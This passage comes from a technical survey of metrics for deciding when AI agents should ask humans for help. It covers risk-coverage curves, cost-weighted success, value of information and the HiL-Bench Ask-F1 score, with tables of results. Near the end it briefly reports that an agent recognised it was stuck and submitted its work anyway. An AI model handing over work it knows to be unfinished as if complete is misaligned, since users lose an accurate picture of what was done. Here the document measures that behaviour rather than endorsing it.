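The choice of measure changes which methods look best. Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six sets of images, resampling the test images 500 times to check that the rankings were stable. On five of the six sets, the top three methods or their order differed between AURC and AUGRC. On CIFAR-10, DG-Res was more accurate than MCD-PE, and its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones better, but AURC placed DG-Res eighth and MCD-PE fifth. AUGRC placed DG-Res third and MCD-PE seventh. A few of DG-Res's 446 errors caused the difference,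 and they were on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled, so in such cases AURC partly measures flaws in the benchmark.

Counting confident failures more heavily has some merit, because no realistic amount of asking will catch them. But a researcher who wants to do this should choose the extra weight explicitly, because AURC's extra weight is a by-product of dividing by *k*. Like the area under the success curve, AUGRC weights all help rates equally. Traub and colleagues suggest using only part of the area when some levels of coverage are irrelevant.

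Models trained to decline questions often have no threshold to vary, so they have no risk-coverage curve or area under it. To compare such a model with a confidence-based method, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) adjusts the confidence-based method's threshold until both answer the same share of questions, then compares their selective risks.

### A strong model or a good ranking

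A low AURC doesn't show that an agent knows when to ask. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) points out that an AURC of 0.05 could come from a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time and has completely random confidence scores. It could also come from a much weaker classifier with perfect scores. The weaker one would be wrong about 30% of the time, as the formula for the lowest possible AURC shows. For a failure rate *R*, Geifman and colleagues approximate it as

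*R* + (1 − *R*) ln(1 − *R*).

They subtract this minimum from the measured AURC and call the result the excess AURC. Perfect confidence scores then get zero at any failure rate, but random scores get about 0.05 at a 5% failure rate and 0.31 at 40%, so the measure still depends on the strength of the model. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* removes this difference by dividing the excess by the excess that random scores would get. The resulting normalised AURC is 0 for perfect scores, 1 for random ones and 0.53 for the invented agent.

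The correction can reverse a comparison. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) uses the probabilities that a second model assigns to estimate how far to trust an agent whose own probabilities are hidden. One of its tests uses whole tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. Two others use single tool calls, some deliberately corrupted. The normalised values below are calculated from the published failure rates and areas.

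| Test | Success rate | AURC | AURC of random scores | Normalised AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service tasks (τ²-bench) | 77.2% | 0.149 | 0.228 | 0.60 |
| Tool calls (NESTFUL) | 61.3% | 0.178 | 0.387 | 0.30 |
| Tool calls (xLAM) | 54.2% | 0.179 | 0.458 | 0.16 |

The customer-service test has the best AURC of the three tests but the worst result after normalisation. Its low area comes mostly from the agent's 77% success rate across all tasks. The confidence scores still have some value there, since the agent succeeded on 86.7% of the half of the 149 tasks with the highest confidence. Spotting a corrupted call is probably also easier than predicting whether a long conversation will end well, so the table is more useful for comparing the measures than for judging the method.

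Normalising AURC does not remove the excess weight it puts on confident failures, because it only rescales the value. Subtracting the best possible value from AUGRC leaves the first term of its formula, which depends on both the confidence ranking and the mix of successes and failures. The simplest way to compare agents that succeed at different rates is to report unaided success and AUROC alongside AUGRC.

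### Whole tasks as single cases

Risk-coverage analysis carries over to agents most easily when a whole task counts as one case and the only decision is whether to hand it to a person. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested whether confidence scores designed for single answers can rank whole tasks for this decision. They ran five language models on 478 tasks, 200 from the tool-use benchmark BFCL-v4 and the rest from the retail, telecom and airline parts of τ²-bench. Each model attempted every task once with random sampling turned off, and the outcome to predict was whether that run succeeded.

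The comparison covered several kinds of confidence score. Some used the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its own actions. For others, the model read the record of its run and judged whether it had succeeded. The rest measured how closely the run agreed with three more attempts at the same task.

To summarise the curves, Bouchard and Chauhan used the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one and negative for a ranking worse than random. One confidence score was calculated from the word probabilities in each turn, with the lowest turn's value used for the whole run. With GPT-4o mini, its ratio was 0.44 on retail tasks and −0.28 on telecom tasks. A company that used this score to send the least confident telecom runs to a person would keep runs with a lower success rate than runs picked at random.

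None of the scores was reliable for every model and dataset. When the best score of each kind was picked for each model and dataset, the average AUROC was 0.63 for word probabilities, 0.69 for the model's own judgement and 0.71 for agreement about which actions to take. Picking the best score after seeing the results inflates all three averages. It should inflate the average for word probabilities most, since that kind had many versions to pick from and self-judgement had only two.

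The airline results separate ability from judgement particularly well because Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both completed 74% of the tasks. When each model estimated the probability that its own run had succeeded, the AUROC was 0.36 for Qwen and 0.66 for MiniMax. With these values, the formula gives an AUGRC of about 0.16 for Qwen and 0.10 for MiniMax, compared with 0.13 for random scores. Each model failed only 13 tasks, so the exact values are very uncertain.

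Some recorded failures may not be the agent's fault. The simulated customer can cause a failure, and on 40 of the 114 retail tasks a language model helps decide whether the run succeeded. AURC would be especially sensitive to such failures among the most confident runs.

Coverage also has a narrow meaning in this study. A "covered" task is one that nobody reviews afterwards. It may still have taken a lot of the customer's time, because the agents could ask the simulated customer as many questions as they liked during the task. All the scores come from finished runs, and the agreement scores need three more runs each. A company could use the scores to choose which finished tasks to check, but by then the agent may have cancelled the wrong flight. The value of *a* in the formula for assisted success then depends on whether the helper can undo the agent's work as well as do the task.

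Risk-coverage analysis can also use graded outcomes. *GroundControl* (2026) draws risk-coverage curves for a navigation agent over 60 episodes, one for failures and another for a loss that also counts inefficient routes. The low-coverage end of such curves is very rough, since 10% coverage is only six episodes.

### Asking in the middle of a task

Risk-coverage analysis assumes that cases are independent and that each has a fixed outcome, whichever threshold the researcher chooses. Image classification fits these assumptions well, because refusing to label one photograph has no effect on the next. But an agent that asks for help at step three of a task changes what it faces at step four. It may also continue on its own after getting an answer, so a task in which it asks for help isn't a rejected task in Chow's sense.

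Part of the analysis still works for an agent that asks whenever its confidence at any step falls below a threshold. If having the option to ask doesn't change how the agent behaves before it asks, a run it finishes without asking is the same as it would have been with asking switched off. A researcher can therefore sort runs made with asking switched off by their least confident step, and calculate task coverage, selective risk and generalised risk at every threshold. In Bouchard and Chauhan's study, this ranking did well on retail tasks but worse than random on telecom tasks.

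*a* now means the success rate of agent and helper together on tasks with at least one request. Researchers can't measure it from unaided runs, because it depends on when the agent asks, whether it understands the answer and what it does afterwards. The formula for assisted success is still correct, but researchers have to measure *a* again at each threshold.

Sun and colleagues, for example, taught a robot policy to call on GPT-6 Astra. The policy's selective risk was zero at 69.5% coverage, so a perfect helper would have brought assisted success to 100%. Assisted success was actually 97.5%, because only 56 of the 61 runs with a call succeeded, which makes *a* about 92%.

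Researchers can also compute coverage by step, which can differ from task coverage as much as the two help rates differ. In KnowNo's food-sorting test, step coverage was 42% and task coverage was 8%. That 8% is four of the 50 trials, too few to estimate a task-level selective risk.

Measuring step-level risk requires judging whether each step was right, which may depend on what happens later. Even with reliable labels, the risks of single steps don't determine the risk of the whole task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task that requires two steps, each of which succeeds half the time. If both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, the task succeeds half the time. If one needs heads and the other tails, the task always fails. In both cases, an agent that reports 50% confidence at each step is perfectly calibrated, but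 multiplying its two scores gives the wrong probability of task success, 25%.

This example assumes that one failed step ruins the task. Many agents can retry a failed search or correct a mistake, so an error at one step may not affect the result. Step-level selective risk would then make the agent look less reliable than it is.

The timing of the confidence measurement also matters. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents hold back when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks. In 63% of the pairs, the reason to stop is visible in the request or the available tools before the agent starts. In the other 37%, it appears only during the work, for example when a tool fails or two sources conflict. These shares result from how the researchers built the benchmark, so they don't measure how often such problems occur in ordinary use. A confidence score taken at the start would miss all the problems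 that appear only during the work, while one taken at the end might come too late to prevent damage.

Lin and colleagues object that risk-coverage curves ignore the cost of stopping partway, such as unfinished work or irreversible actions. They argue for measuring the "intervention advantage", which is how much better the outcome would be if someone stepped in now instead of letting the agent continue. A ranking by risk treats two tasks the same if they are equally likely to fail, even when answering the agent's question would rescue only one of them.

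Measuring this advantage requires running the same task from the moment of the request, once with help and once without. On the tasks where Sun and colleagues' robot called Astra, it succeeded about 92% of the time when it could consult Astra and 78% of the time when the tasks were replayed without Astra, so the calls raised the success rate by roughly 14 percentage points. Such a replay is easy in a simulator, but a live website or a real customer is harder to reset, and Lin and colleagues note that researchers have no standard way to estimate the advantage yet.

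## How can success and the cost of asking be combined in one number?

When the robot policy in the previous section called on GPT-6 Astra, the calls raised its success rate by roughly 14 percentage points on the tasks concerned. That gain is worth having if a call costs little, but not if a call costs as much as a whole task is worth. *Cost-weighted success* makes this comparison explicit by subtracting a price for each request from the value of the completed tasks:

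cost-weighted success = *V* × share of tasks completed − *c* × requests per task.

*V* is how much better it is to complete a task than to fail it, and *c* is the penalty for one request, in the same units. If *V* is 1 and *c* is 0.2, five requests cancel out the gain from completing one task.

### When a question is worth its price

The same two numbers give a rule for a single decision. Suppose an agent would complete a task with probability *p* by itself and with probability *q* if it asked for help. Acting alone is worth *pV* on average, and asking is worth *qV* − *c*. The agent should therefore ask when

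(*q* − *p*)*V* > *c*,

which means that the gain in success probability, times the value of the task, exceeds the price of asking. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, state this rule for an assistant that answers ambiguous questions.

The kitchen robot with two bowls has *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 1. If only a warm lunch worth 1 is at stake, the robot should ask whenever the penalty for asking is below 0.5. If the wrong bowl also ruins a microwave worth 20 lunches, *V* is 21, and the robot should ask whenever the penalty is below 10.5 lunches.

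With a perfect helper, the rule is to ask whenever the chance of failure exceeds *c*/*V*, which has the same form as Chow's rule for rejecting an input. A confidence threshold therefore implies a value of *c*/*V*, even if nobody chose one. If an agent's confidence scores are accurate and it asks whenever they fall below 90%, it counts each request as a loss of a tenth of a task.

This way of deciding when to ask is older than language-model agents. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), applied it to LookOut, a Microsoft program that scanned a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then open the calendar, ask the user, or do nothing. Horvitz gave each combination of the program's choice and the user's wish a value from 0 to 1, and the best choice was the one with the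 highest expected value. Some invented values show how this works:

| LookOut's choice | User wants to schedule | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Open the calendar | 1 | 0 |

If the user wants to schedule with probability *P*, doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.8*P*, asking is worth 0.8 + 0.1*P*, and opening the calendar is worth *P*. Asking is best when *P* is between 22% and 89%. Below that range the program should do nothing, and above that range it should open the calendar without asking.

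Horvitz pointed out that the values change with the user's situation. For example, an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else. The same reasoning applies to questions. If concentration lowers the value of an unwanted question from 0.8 to 0.5, the range in which LookOut should ask shrinks to 42–83%.

### What an answer is worth before it arrives

To use the ask-or-act rule, an agent must estimate how much an answer would help before hearing it. Decision theorists call this the *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI). It is the average result of deciding after learning a fact, minus the result of deciding now.

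*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents that use software tools. In one example, a person asks an agent to text Maya, who has a home number and a work number. If both are equally likely, the agent is right half the time without asking and every time after asking, so the EVPI is 0.5. The person also asks the agent to "call Alex from work". There are two Alexes in the contacts, but only one has a work number, so the EVPI of asking which Alex to call is zero.

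To value a question with several possible answers, the agent finds the most likely option that fits each answer, adds up the current probabilities of those options, and subtracts the probability of the most likely option overall. The accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the probabilities. Suri and colleagues' agent treats all possible values of a missing detail as equally likely, so the question about Maya's number would be worth 0.5 even if the person had texted her work number every day for a year.

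On ambiguous requests, with GPT-4o as the underlying model, their agent got 59.7% of tool calls right and asked 1.39 questions per task, compared with 55.7% and 2.56 for the most accurate rival. The agent subtracts a penalty only when a question returns to a detail it has already asked about. Raising the weight of that penalty from 0 to 0.5 cut questions by 18% to 27%, while the accuracy measures changed by less than 3%. However, the penalty doesn't discourage a needless first question, and the agent still asked 1.08 questions on average when the request already contained everything necessary.

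*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assigns a cost to every question. The agent estimates the value of each candidate question and asks the most valuable one only if its value exceeds that cost. In the paper's tests, a correct guess in an animal game is worth 1 and a correct medical diagnosis is worth 10. At a cost of 0.05, a question is worth asking if it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points in the animal game, or more than half a percentage point in the diagnosis.

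This method considers one question at a time, which can make it stop asking too early. Suppose an agent has to book a room without knowing whether the person wants Thursday or Friday, or a large room or a small one. All four combinations are equally likely, so a guess succeeds 25% of the time. Asking about either the day or the size raises that to 50%, a gain of 0.25. If each question subtracts 0.3 from the score, neither is worth asking by itself, so an agent that looks only one question ahead would guess and score 0.25 on average. Asking both questions would guarantee success and score 1 − 0.6 = 0.40.

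### Break-even prices

For the invented agent with 100 tasks, the best policy depends on *c*, the penalty for each request. With a perfect helper and a value of 1 for each successful task, never asking scores 0.60 at any *c*. Asking on the 30 tasks where the agent is least confident scores 0.84 − 0.3*c*, and asking on every task scores 1 − *c*.

| Price per request | Never ask | Ask on 30 tasks | Always ask |
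|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.10 |

Always asking scores highest when the penalty per request, *c*, is 0.2, but selective asking scores highest when it is 0.3. The two policies tie when 0.84 − 0.3*c* = 1 − *c*, which gives *c* = 0.16/0.7, or about 0.23. Selective asking ties with never asking when 0.84 − 0.3*c* = 0.60, which gives *c* = 0.80. Selective asking is therefore the best of the three policies when *c* is between about 0.23 and 0.80.

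These limits are also failure rates. The agent fails 16 of the 70 tasks it attempts alone (23%) and would fail 24 of the 30 it asks about (80%). Because a perfect helper turns every failure into a success, the average gain from asking about a group of tasks equals the group's failure rate. The 70 tasks aren't worth asking about if the penalty per request is above 0.23, and the other 30 aren't either if it is above 0.80. The curve of success against help rate has a slope of 0.80 up to 30 requests and 0.23 after that, so choosing a penalty amounts to choosing a point on the curve.

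A worse helper lowers the break-even costs per request. If the helper completes 80% of whatever tasks it receives, selective asking beats never asking only when a request costs less than 0.60. Always asking beats selective asking only below about 0.03, because the agent already completes 77% of the 70 tasks it keeps when it asks selectively.

Break-even prices can also be used to compare real agents without agreeing on a price per question. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on customer-service and shopping tasks with simulated users. On the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and earned 5.5 more points of reward, out of 100, than it did without asking. GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 questions and gained 31.9 points. GPT-4.1's questions are therefore worth asking, on average, only if each costs less than about 0.01 of a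 task. For Astra, the limit is about 0.20.

### Why one price per request is too simple

These calculations apply the same penalty to every request, but requests differ in how much they interrupt people, how long they take to answer and how long they delay the task. A delay of an hour might not matter for a literature search but could ruin a flight booking.

Some questions are more tiring to answer than others. Zhang and colleagues give each question a penalty of one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if the answer was unnecessary or the agent could have found it without asking. A language model scores both additions. To check the result, two annotators compared pairs of conversations. When both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators picked the one with the higher total penalty as more tiring in 75% of judgements, not counting ties.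 When the numbers differed, they picked the one with more questions in only 62.5%.

Nearly all the improvement came from the extra penalty for questions that weren't worth asking. With that penalty alone, the score agreed with the annotators 73.6% of the time, so the penalty for difficult reading added little. However, the annotators were reading simulated conversations and weren't interrupted in their own work. The study therefore supports penalizing pointless questions more heavily, but it doesn't measure how much an interruption burdens the user.

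A question can also change what people do after they answer it. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who had answered a language model's clarifying questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing its response, compared with 81 seconds for people who hadn't been asked anything. Reviews were shorter for both correct and erroneous responses. A penalty for each request doesn't account for the time saved or the risk that a less careful reviewer misses an error.

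### Several agents sharing one person

Wang and colleagues split the price into parts in their October 2026 model of several agents that share one person. Each agent has one task, and each task lacks one fact. The agent can search old records for the fact, get on with work that doesn't depend on it, or wait, while a central controller decides when to send its question to the person. The person is free in any given period with a fixed probability and answers at most one question per period. The model has four costs:

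- a delay cost for every period in which a task remains unfinished, which is higher for urgent tasks
- a search cost each time an agent looks through the records
- a notification cost for every question sent to the person
- an answer cost for every question the person answers.

The goal is the lowest expected total. After sending a question, an agent can keep searching, and it withdraws the question if it finds the fact first.

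Separating the costs changes which behaviour looks good. In one example, the records contain the fact half the time, a search costs 0.1, the other costs are 1, and the person is free in half the periods. If the agent can't withdraw a question, the best plan is to search first and ask only if the search fails. The expected cost is 3.60, and the person answers half the time. If the agent can withdraw a question, the best plan is to ask immediately. The person answers 75% of the time, but the expected cost falls to 3.55. The extra notifications and answers add 0.75, while finishing sooner saves 0.75 and searching less saves 0.05. An agent scored on its number of requests would look worse, even though the total cost had fallen.

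Wang and colleagues also prove that, in their model, no ranking of questions is always optimal if each question's priority depends only on its own task. Such rankings, in which the person answers the highest-priority question first, are common. In their example, a search finds the missing fact 75% of the time for an urgent task, A, and 10% of the time for a less urgent task, B. With just these two tasks, the person should answer A first, at an expected cost of 6.10 compared with 6.14 for answering B first. If there is also a third task, C, which is even less urgent but whose missing fact only the person can supply, the person should answer B first, at an expected cost of 7.36 compared with 7.65 for answering A first.

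The order changes because A will probably find its own fact while the person answers B, leaving the person free for C. If the person answers A first, B and C will probably both have to wait. A and B are the same in both situations, so any score based on each task alone ranks them the same way in both and is wrong in one.

Calculating the best plan exactly takes too long when there are many tasks. Wang and colleagues instead estimate the future cost of each task on its own, then add the extra cost that each pair of tasks incurs by sharing the person, so the cost of a question depends on which other agents are waiting. Suppose two agents can only wait for answers, and their delay costs are 4 and 1 per period. If the person is free half the time, the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so sharing adds a cost of 2.

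In tests on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each, this method's cost averaged 0.07% above the optimum and was 1.87% above it in the worst case. Its cost was 18% lower than that of always asking about the most urgent task, 31% lower than that of asking in random order, and 29% lower than that of searching once before asking.

Taking the shared person into account produces less than half of those savings. A version that weighed searching against asking but ignored the other agents averaged only 1.24% above the optimum. Sharing matters more in larger groups. With 48 tasks, the full method's cost was 12% lower than that version's.

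The model assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct, and that the system has accurate estimates of how likely the records are to contain each fact, how likely a search is to find it, and how often the person is free. Wrong estimates raised the average gap from the optimum to at most 0.74%, but one case was 10.3% above the optimum. More importantly, the agents never act on a guess, so every task eventually succeeds. The model can therefore compare ways of getting an answer, but it can't identify when guessing is better than asking, which is the choice the ask-or-act rule addresses.

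### Where the prices come from

One way to set the penalty for a request is to compare the time it takes with the time a completed task saves. Suppose a completed task saves someone 30 minutes and each request takes them three, including getting back to what they were doing. The penalty is then 0.1 of a task. If the task saves only ten minutes, the penalty is 0.3. In the 100-task example, raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.3 makes selective asking better than always asking.

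The time an interruption takes doesn't measure all of its harm. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment on interruptions by Mark, Gudith and Klocke, who summarize the result in their paper's subtitle as "more speed and stress". If people work faster after an interruption because they feel under pressure, a penalty based on minutes could count the interruption as a benefit.

Another way is to let users choose. LookOut came with default values, but users could change them or directly set the probabilities at which it would ask or act. Setting a threshold is probably easier for most people than assigning a value to an interruption, and the threshold implies such a value anyway. Berant and colleagues suggest inferring such values from users' preferences or feedback but leave this to future work.

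Researchers who train agents to ask often choose penalties by trial and error. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) subtracts 0.1 from the training reward for a question that takes the user moderate effort to answer and 0.5 for one that takes a lot. These penalties reduced the average number of questions from 4.65 to 0.81 and raised the share of good ones from 51% to 90%. However, the average number of good questions also fell, from 2.39 to 0.72, and adding a small bonus for easy, useful questions raised it only to 1.02. The penalties were too high if the agent needed the answers it stopped asking for, and the share of good questions doesn't measure that.

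Rewards can also favour asking. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), an agent gains 0.8 for a question that addresses a missing detail, loses 0.8 for one that doesn't, and loses 2.0 for answering before it has asked about the missing details. This makes sense for training an agent that asks too little, but as a measure of performance it would count the benefit of a good question twice, when the agent asks it and again when the answer leads to success. Other rewards score the questions themselves, including one built from Ask-F1, which combines the relevance of an agent's questions with the share of missing information they resolve.

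An agent trained with one penalty for asking may behave badly with another. Berant and colleagues therefore trained a small model on a range of penalties and gave it the penalty along with each query. A perfect answer earned 100 points. As the penalty per question rose from 0 to 2 to 20 points, the share of ambiguous queries on which the model asked a question fell from 55% to 43% to 18%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received the same penalties in its instructions but no special training, instead asked more often as the penalty rose, from 24% to 50%.

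### One agreed price or a range

The case for one agreed price is that it gives a single ranking. A benchmark with one price can have a leaderboard, and a developer can train an agent to improve its score. Without an agreed price, the designers of almost any reasonable method can look for one at which it wins. Dong and colleagues' results at five prices show how much room this leaves. They compared their method with the best of several rivals, whose settings they tuned separately at each price:

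| Price per question | Best rival | Its score | Dong and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

A paper that reported results only for a penalty of 0.05 per request would show a large win, while one that used only 0.20 would show the method doing worse than never asking for help. Agreeing on a penalty in advance would prevent this selective reporting, but the winner would still depend on the penalty chosen. A benchmark that used 0.05 would be a poor guide for someone whose helper is busy enough to justify 0.20.

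Averaging scores over a range of penalties per help request doesn't avoid the need to choose a penalty. If an agent behaves the same way at every penalty, its average score equals its score at the average penalty. Averaging evenly over penalties from 0 to 1 is therefore the same as choosing 0.5, which is probably too high for most questions.

Extreme penalties can dominate such an average. Berant and colleagues also deduct up to five points for each word of an answer, so a 20-word answer can lose all 100 points. On ambiguous questions, Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate than their trained model (30.6 points compared with 19.9). Averaged over all the penalty levels, however, Gemini 3 Flash scored −19.9 and the trained model scored 6.6, largely because Gemini 3 Flash too often listed answers to several interpretations.

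Zhang and colleagues report reward and attention cost separately because users differ in how much reward they would give up to avoid a unit of cost, and nobody knows that exchange rate in advance. They also give break-even rates. In their customer-service tests, limiting agents to three questions lowered the attention cost by 36% and the reward by 2.8 points. The questions beyond that limit added about 1.8 points per unit of cost, so the limit suits anyone who would give up more than that to avoid one unit. The best limit also depended on the model. At a rate of three points per unit, the three models that gained most from their questions did best with a limit of two or three, while the other five did best with a limit of one.

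If an agent's behaviour is fixed, reporting its score across a range of penalties per request takes no extra experiments, because each score can be calculated from its success rate and average number of requests. Agents that adjust to the penalty, such as those of Dong and colleagues and Berant and colleagues, need a separate run at each one. A single agreed penalty makes most sense when everyone has the same kind of task and helper, for example within one company. A public benchmark can still publish a ranking at one penalty, provided its designers choose the penalty before seeing the results and also publish the penalties at which the ranking would change.

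## How can a score tell a needed question from a wasted one?

Suppose two agents each book 100 meeting rooms for people who forgot to mention the day and the room size. Both agents ask two questions per booking, and both get half the bookings right. The first asks about the day and the colour of the chairs, which doesn't matter, and then guesses the size. The second asks about the day and the size, but makes a mistake in the booking system half the time. Their success rates and help rates are the same, so their cost-weighted success is also the same, whatever the penalty per request. But half of the first agent's questions were unnecessary, and the two agents need different fixes.

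A score that separates these agents needs a definition of a necessary question. Under the simplest definition, a request is necessary if the agent would have failed the task without help. This shows whether an agent asks on the right tasks, but it still doesn't separate the two booking agents, since both needed help with nearly every booking.

### Asking on the right tasks

In *I Need Help! Evaluating LLM's Ability to Ask for Users' Support*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2024) applied this definition to text-to-SQL, the task of turning a plain-language question about a database into a query in SQL. Each question in their dataset came with a human-written hint, such as how to calculate a financial indicator. The model scored how much it needed the hint and received it if the score passed a threshold. The researchers ran every model with and without the hints, so they knew which questions it got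 wrong without help.

The *Delta-Burden Curve* plots the gain in correct queries against the share of questions on which the model asked. It is the curve of success against task help rate, with unaided success subtracted. The area under it is rescaled so that random asking scores 0.5 for every model. This scale depends on how much the hints help each model, so the area can be used to compare ways of asking within one model but not across models.

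To explain the shape of a curve, Wu and colleagues used three more measures:

- precision of asking = requests on tasks the agent would have failed ÷ all requests
- recall of asking = requests on tasks the agent would have failed ÷ all tasks it would have failed
- flip rate = (wrong answers the hint corrected − right answers it spoiled) ÷ all requests.

The height of the curve is the help rate multiplied by the flip rate. The invented agent that asks on 30 of 100 tasks, 24 of which it would have failed, has a precision of 80% and a recall of 60%. With a perfect helper, its flip rate is also 80%, so its gain is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, or 24 tasks in 100. If it misunderstood half of the useful answers, its precision and recall would stay the same, but it would gain only 12 tasks.

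When GPT-3.5 wrote a query first and then decided whether to ask for help, it picked out its own errors better than chance, but its flip rate was low and the area under its curve was 0.47, slightly worse than random. Wu and colleagues conclude that recognising a need for help and using it are separate abilities. The flip rate was probably low partly because the errors a model spots most easily are on questions too hard for a hint to help.

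The models tested are now outdated. Four of the seven did no better than asking at random until they could see the result of running their query. GPT-4 Turbo did best, with an area of 0.66 after seeing the result. Hints raised its share of correct queries from 31% to 49%, so perfect timing would have scored about 0.91, assuming no hint turned a correct query into a wrong one.

A weakness of this definition is that a request on a question the model would get wrong without a hint counts towards precision even when the hint doesn't help. GPT-4 Turbo got 69% of the questions wrong without hints, and the hints corrected only about a quarter of those, net of any correct answers they spoiled. The model also couldn't choose what to ask, because each question had one fixed hint.

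### HiL-Bench

HiL-Bench, which the data company Scale AI released in April 2026, scores the questions themselves. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues built it from 150 software tasks and 150 text-to-SQL tasks in existing benchmarks (*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, 2026). Trained annotators inserted three to five *blockers* into each task, 1,131 in total. A blocker is missing, ambiguous or contradictory information that the agent must clear up to complete the task.

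Missing information makes up 42% of the blockers, such as the definition of "quick" in a task to count "quick pit stops". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a filter for countries in the Middle East, which users would define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names southern ones. Every blocker must be realistic and have one exact answer that the agent can't guess, look up or infer from the answer to another blocker.

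Agents discover many blockers only while doing the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the text-to-SQL tasks but couldn't inspect the databases, it resolved 11% of the blockers, compared with just over 60% when it had full access.

The agent asks questions through a tool called ask_human, but a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, judges them instead of a human. It compares each question with a description of every blocker in the task and a list of ways to ask about it. If the question targets a blocker, the tool returns the answer the annotators wrote. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Elfeki and colleagues used fixed replies so that each question is plainly right or wrong. They chose an open model that won't change so that other researchers can reproduce the scores.

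The researchers checked this judge against human labels. Of the questions it accepted, 97% were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant ones. They set the higher target for the first figure because, they explain, rejecting valid questions would undermine the benchmark, but the second figure is the one that measures such rejections. If rejections are independent, an agent that asks one good question about each of four blockers gets all four answers only 69% of the time (0.91⁴) and otherwise has to rephrase. The researchers partly corrected for this by adding more phrasings to tasks where the judge rejected too many relevant questions.

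Each agent attempts the tasks in three conditions: with the blockers and no way to ask, with all the missing information supplied at the start, and with the blockers and ask_human. The researchers kept a task only if reference models passed it at most 5% of the time in the first condition and at least one model came close to 90% in the second. The first requirement removes tasks an agent can pass by guessing, and the second removes tasks that are too hard even with complete instructions.

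### How Ask-F1 works

*Ask-F1* combines the precision of the questions with the share of blockers they resolve:

- precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions
- recall = resolved blockers ÷ all blockers
- Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The last line is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller of its two inputs. Elfeki and colleagues chose it to stop agents from raising their scores by flooding the helper with questions. In their example, an agent asks 50 questions on a task with five blockers and resolves four of them. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Ask-F1 is then 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 ÷ 0.88, or 14.5%, whereas a plain average would give 44%.

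Ask-F1 also separates the two booking agents. The one that asks about chairs scores 50%, because its precision and recall are both 50%, while the one that can't work the booking system scores 100%.

Elfeki and colleagues report the results below for the four models in the main experiment. A task counts as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Tasks | Model | Passed, all information given | Passed, with ask_human | Questions per task | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
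|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-SQL | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 1.0 | 55.3% | 14.0% | 22.3% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 1.7 | 54.3% | 22.7% | 32.1% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 6.6 | 35.6% | 59.2% | 44.5% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 4.5 | 54.3% | 61.2% | 57.5% |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 1.5 | 56.5% | 23.5% | 33.2% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 1.8 | 52.3% | 27.0% | 35.6% |
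| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 2.7 | 47.5% | 36.2% | 41.1% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 4.7 | 26.3% | 34.6% | 29.9% |

Every model's success rate fell by more than half when it had to identify what information was missing. The two GPT models asked too few questions, and about half of those were relevant. On text-to-SQL tasks, Gemini resolved almost as many blockers as Opus but asked two more questions per task.

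Some of these figures are uncertain because Elfeki and colleagues report them inconsistently. They give GPT-5.3-Codex's precision on text-to-SQL as 25% in one table and 55% in another, and Opus's pass rate on software tasks as 12% in one and 9% in the other.

Their analysis of failed runs supports the distinction between recognising a need for help and acting on it. They report that in one class of failed text-to-SQL runs, Opus recognised that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway in nine of 20 runs (45%) when it had no way to ask, and in eight of 20 when it could ask. The pattern persists across both conditions but rests on very few runs.

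### Does a better Ask-F1 mean more completed tasks?

On software tasks, Gemini had the best Ask-F1 and Opus the worst, yet Opus passed the most tasks. Opus passed about 14 and Gemini about eight, a difference that could be chance. But the reversal also makes sense, because the two models resolved nearly the same share of blockers. Opus had a lower Ask-F1 because it asked more irrelevant questions, which annoy the helper but don't make the task fail.

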